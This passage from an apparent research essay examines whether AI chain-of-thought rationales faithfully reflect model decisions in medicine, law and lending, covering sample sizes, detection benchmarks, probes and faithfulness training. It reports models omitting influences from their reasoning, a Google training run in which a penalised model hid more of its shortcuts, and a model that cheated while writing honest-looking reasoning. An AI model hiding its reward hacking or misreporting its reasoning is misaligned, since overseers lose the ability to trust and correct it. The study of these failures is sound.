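If $u$ is 60%, about the rate for the model that disclosed hints least often in Young's experiments, that is six patients. If $u$ is 10%, it is one. A hospital without routine scans would need a $u$ of 2% to get down to one patient, so the same model could pass in the first hospital and fail in the second.

Hospitals rarely know these numbers precisely, but rough estimates can still help them decide where to spend money. In the hospital without scans, an omission rate of 60% harms 30 patients a year. Introducing scans would spare 24 of them, and cutting the omission rate to 10% would spare 25. The scans would also catch wrong diagnoses unrelated to referral notes.

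### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester examines 30 cases and finds no omissions. If the true omission rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx 3/n$

The table also includes two results with some failures, for which the calculation is similar.

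| Cases | Failures found | True rate could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Thirty cases without a failure are just enough to support a failure-rate threshold of 10%, while a threshold of 2% takes about 150. Sadhu and colleagues used 30 cases for most of their tests of legal citations, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out a failure rate of nearly 10%.

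A case counts towards these totals only if the note changed the answer, so a test needs many more questions than the totals themselves. When Hase and Potts added suggestions to exam questions for gpt-oss-120b, one set of six suggestions changed the answer 16% of the time on average. At that rate, a tester needs nearly 1,900 questions, each run with and without the suggestion, to collect 300 usable cases.

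The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the model will be used on. Running 30 patients' records ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent cases, and 300 notes by the same doctor might share quirks.

### Judging a single rationale

The surgeon can't tell from a low average rate of unfaithfulness whether the rationale in front of her is one of the exceptions. *FaithCoT-Bench* tested how well eleven methods detect unfaithfulness in individual rationales. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 rationales by four models as faithful or unfaithful, and the researchers compared each method's results with the labels.

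The best method overall was to have another language model judge the whole rationale. The table gives this method's F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting unfaithful rationales.

| Model that wrote the rationale | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
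| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

A score of 50 is poor. If 20 of 100 rationales are unfaithful, a judge that flags 20 and is right about 10 of them scores 50. The scores were lower for the two commercial models, and the researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful text. They also conclude that detection is harder in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as biology, but biology has the highest score in the table.

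These results look even weaker against simple baselines. The experts labelled 389 of 1,183 rationales unfaithful, so a program that flagged every rationale would score about 50. A program that flagged only rationales for wrong answers would score 52, because the experts labelled 52% of those unfaithful, compared with 23% of the rationales for right answers. Most of the methods that edit the reasoning or the question scored below 50, though the baseline varies by model and subject. A doctor most needs a warning when the model is wrong, but *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which audits the same labels, concludes that detection with such metrics fails in those cases.

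The labels are also questionable, because the experts read only the text and looked for signs such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. A language model that reads the same text has a natural advantage at matching their verdicts, but this doesn't show that it can detect a cause that leaves no trace in the text. Both the experts and the model would probably have judged the loan rationales that never mentioned religion to be faithful.

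False alarms are another problem. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models looked for steps that researchers had altered. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of them but flagged 29.6% of the correct steps. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 92% and flagged 10.4% of the correct steps. Even at o4-mini's rate, a rationale with ten correct steps would have about a two-thirds chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Doctors would soon stop reading warnings that were wrong this often.

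For an important decision, the surgeon would do better to test the influence she suspects. She could have the hospital run the patient's record ten times with the referral note and ten times without it. If the model diagnoses appendicitis every time with the note and only twice without it, she knows the note affects the diagnosis, whatever the rationale contains. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but it can only reveal influences that someone thought to check.

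### New models and new tasks

A model that passes a faithfulness test on exam questions may fail it on a hospital's patients. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, the share of rationales that experts labelled unfaithful rose from 18% on easy logic questions to 38% on hard ones. In biology, it rose from 20% on typical questions to 74% on unusual ones. Accuracy doesn't carry over reliably either. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's exam results only weakly predicted its performance on real clinical cases, and the ranking of models could reverse.

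An update can change a model's faithfulness without any visible drop in quality. When NVIDIA trained its driving model to reason better, the grades for its reasoning rose, but the reasoning matched the car's path less well. Barez and colleagues also warn that further training may bring back unfaithful behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. A hospital should therefore ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, and repeat the test when the version changes. It should also repeat the test after a change to the prompt or to the program that summarises the reasoning, since either can change what doctors read.

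A new test can reveal an ability in a model that hasn't changed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. Such a model could more easily leave something out, so a pass on an older test may deserve less weight once a result like this appears.

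### Alternatives to trusting the text

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The scorecard in the earlier loan example is such a model. Its points determine the decision, so an explanation that reports them correctly is faithful. But a scorecard uses information entered on a form, and if a language model fills in the form from the applicant's letters, a hidden influence can affect the entries.

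Making language models themselves interpretable is much harder. Barez and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most connection weights set to zero. This made it easier to identify the parts responsible for a behaviour, but the models performed worse than ordinary ones, and a model of this kind large enough to match an ordinary one would currently be impractical. Even in such a model, the written reasoning might not match the computation, though researchers could more easily see where the two differ.

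Another approach is to have the model write the problem as formal steps and let an ordinary program compute the answer from them. Liu and colleagues list this among the existing ways to improve faithfulness. The program uses only those steps, so they are guaranteed to determine the answer. The weak point is the translation into formal steps. In the tenancy dispute, suppose that the landlord may keep the deposit if rent was unpaid at the end of the lease, and that the tenant paid two days late. The model must enter either "paid" or "unpaid". If it enters "unpaid" because of the tenant's name, the program will apply the rule correctly and the tenant will lose. The bias remains, but it is now in a single entry, where a lawyer can find it more easily than in a page of argument.

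Translation errors also add up. If a case needs ten entries and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, all ten will be right in only 82% of cases. In the earlier tests on confidentiality agreements, a solver working from Claude's formulas was right less often than Claude was when it judged the agreements itself. Someone also has to write the rules, and much of medicine and law has no rules precise enough for a program.

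Experts in any field can check a rationale against independent sources. A doctor compares the stated findings with the patient's record, and a lawyer looks up the cited cases. Checking mainly takes expert time. It may be enough for a single decision, but it can't show what caused the model's answer.

It also tends to miss what the rationale leaves out, because the reader starts from the text. Jiang and colleagues report that omissions are a bigger problem than invented content in long answers on general subjects, and early clinical evidence they cite suggests the same. They describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the minor items on doctors' checklists but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical items. A reviewer should therefore list the critical facts from the patient's record before opening the rationale. Jiang and colleagues also recommend capping the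 total score when a safety item is missed, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend correcting agreement between reviewers for chance, which hospitals that use several reviewers should do. Two reviewers who each approved 90% of rationales at random would agree on 82%, so agreement of 85% would be only slightly better than chance.

Tests on activations are the only alternative that examines the model's computation, but the most detailed ones take a lot of resources and are hard to apply to large models. A probe, which is a small program trained to recognise something such as deception from the activations, takes fewer resources. *Two Regimes* cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied to activations recorded after the reasoning detected the influence of hints better than monitors that read the text. Probes applied to activations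 recorded before the reasoning did about as well as the text monitors.

That result suggests that the written reasoning added little for detecting hints, but probes don't always help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes direct comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. Probes did as well or better on several tasks but didn't help an AI agent that was auditing other models. A probe also finds a correlation, which is weaker evidence than an intervention. A hospital that rents a commercial model can't run a probe, so it would depend on the developer to run it and report the result honestly.

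### Training for faithfulness

Developers could also try to make the text itself more faithful. Hase and Potts reward a model for writing reasoning from which another model can predict its behaviour. Suppose a prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is C, and the model writes a textbook argument for C. A second model, the simulator, reads the argument and predicts what the first model would answer without the professor. The argument never mentions the professor, so the simulator predicts C. If the model in fact answers B without the opinion, the reasoning was misleading. The score is

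$F = 1$ if $g(x, r, y, x') = y'$, and $0$ otherwise

where $x$ is the prompt with the opinion, $r$ and $y$ are the model's reasoning and answer, $x'$ is the prompt without the opinion, $y'$ is the model's answer to it, and $g$ is the simulator's prediction.

When the reasoning scores 0, the researchers have the model rewrite it to admit the professor's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. They then train the model towards the rewritten text and away from the original. A model that always claimed the professor had influenced it would not score well, because the simulator would predict wrongly whenever the opinion had made no difference.

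The method raised the simulator's score at detecting such influences by about 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it catches and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly doesn't flag. Describing the test to the model in the prompt, or asking it to reason for longer, helped less. The tests included legal questions, but every question had only two possible answers.

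However, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the researchers replaced the planted opinions with general changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The training also did not carry over to prompts that argue against an answer. After such training, a model's rationale might mention that a referral note suggested appendicitis but omit that another note had ruled out a kidney stone. The model's answers may also follow the professor's opinion as often as before. The method aims only to make the rationale mention this influence, which helps a doctor only if they read it.

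Training a model to reason may increase disclosure even when that isn't a goal of the training. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same developer. Part of the difference may be due to length, since a longer text has more chances to mention a hint.

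### When training rewards how the reasoning looks

Hase and Potts score reasoning by whether a prediction about the model's behaviour comes true. Scoring how the reasoning looks is riskier, as an accident at Google illustrates. During a small training run, the system that penalised the model for shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task properly) had access to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the account of this run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

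| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | 100 (baseline) | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | 100 (baseline) | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggest that it was taking more shortcuts, since signs of them rose by 26%. But mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it had become much more honest. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

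This was one run, and the model was not part of any product. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

Avoiding direct penalties on the reasoning may not be enough to keep it faithful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training a model with a common penalty for drifting too far from the text it would have written before training. The model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would have written honest-sounding reasoning, so the penalty discouraged writing about cheating.

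Developers who adopt a faithfulness standard will be tempted to train their models to pass it. If the test only checks whether the text mentions a referral note, training could produce models that mention notes whether or not the notes affected their answers. A test that compares the text with what the model does when the note is removed is harder to pass this way. Developers should still keep some cases and some kinds of influence out of training, so that the final test can show whether the model is faithful beyond what it was trained on.

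### Cost, gaming and lost explanations

Critics could reasonably object that such testing is too expensive, mainly because it requires expert time. The earlier test with 300 usable cases takes about 3,750 model responses, which are cheap to generate, but if a lawyer needs 20 minutes to write and check each altered case, 300 cases take 100 hours. A small clinic can't afford that for every update. Developers could run the general tests once and publish the results, and each clinic could then run a smaller test on its own cases and accept a wider margin of error. Barez and colleagues also suggest cutting costs by training a model to recognise rationales that did not drive the answer, though they don't know whether it would learn anything meaningful.

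The cost of testing also depends on what an organisation claims about its model's text. If a company presents the text as an argument for people to check, it needs only evidence that the text helps them check the decision. It needs the expensive tests if it presents the text as the reason for a decision or relies on it for safety. Where the law requires true reasons, as it does when American lenders refuse credit, the lender has to find out what drove the decision, whatever it claims about the text.

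Companies will probably game the tests if the tests are public and never change. An independent tester with unpublished cases would make this harder. The tester should also read the text that users read, because a hint can appear in a model's raw reasoning but not in its reply.

Strict standards could also do harm if companies responded by removing explanations. The radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning made better diagnoses than those who worked without AI, even though nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chain-of-thought for communication and monitoring. Companies can still show a rationale that fails a faithfulness test if they label it differently, such as "an argument for this diagnosis" instead of "why the model chose this diagnosis".

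A new label might not change how people read the text, though. In the study with engineering exam problems, readers mostly believed that an argument written by a different model had shown them how the first model reached its answer. A hospital that relabels its rationales should check whether doctors treat them differently. If doctors don't, and the rationales make them accept more wrong diagnoses without helping them accept more right ones, the hospital should remove the rationales.
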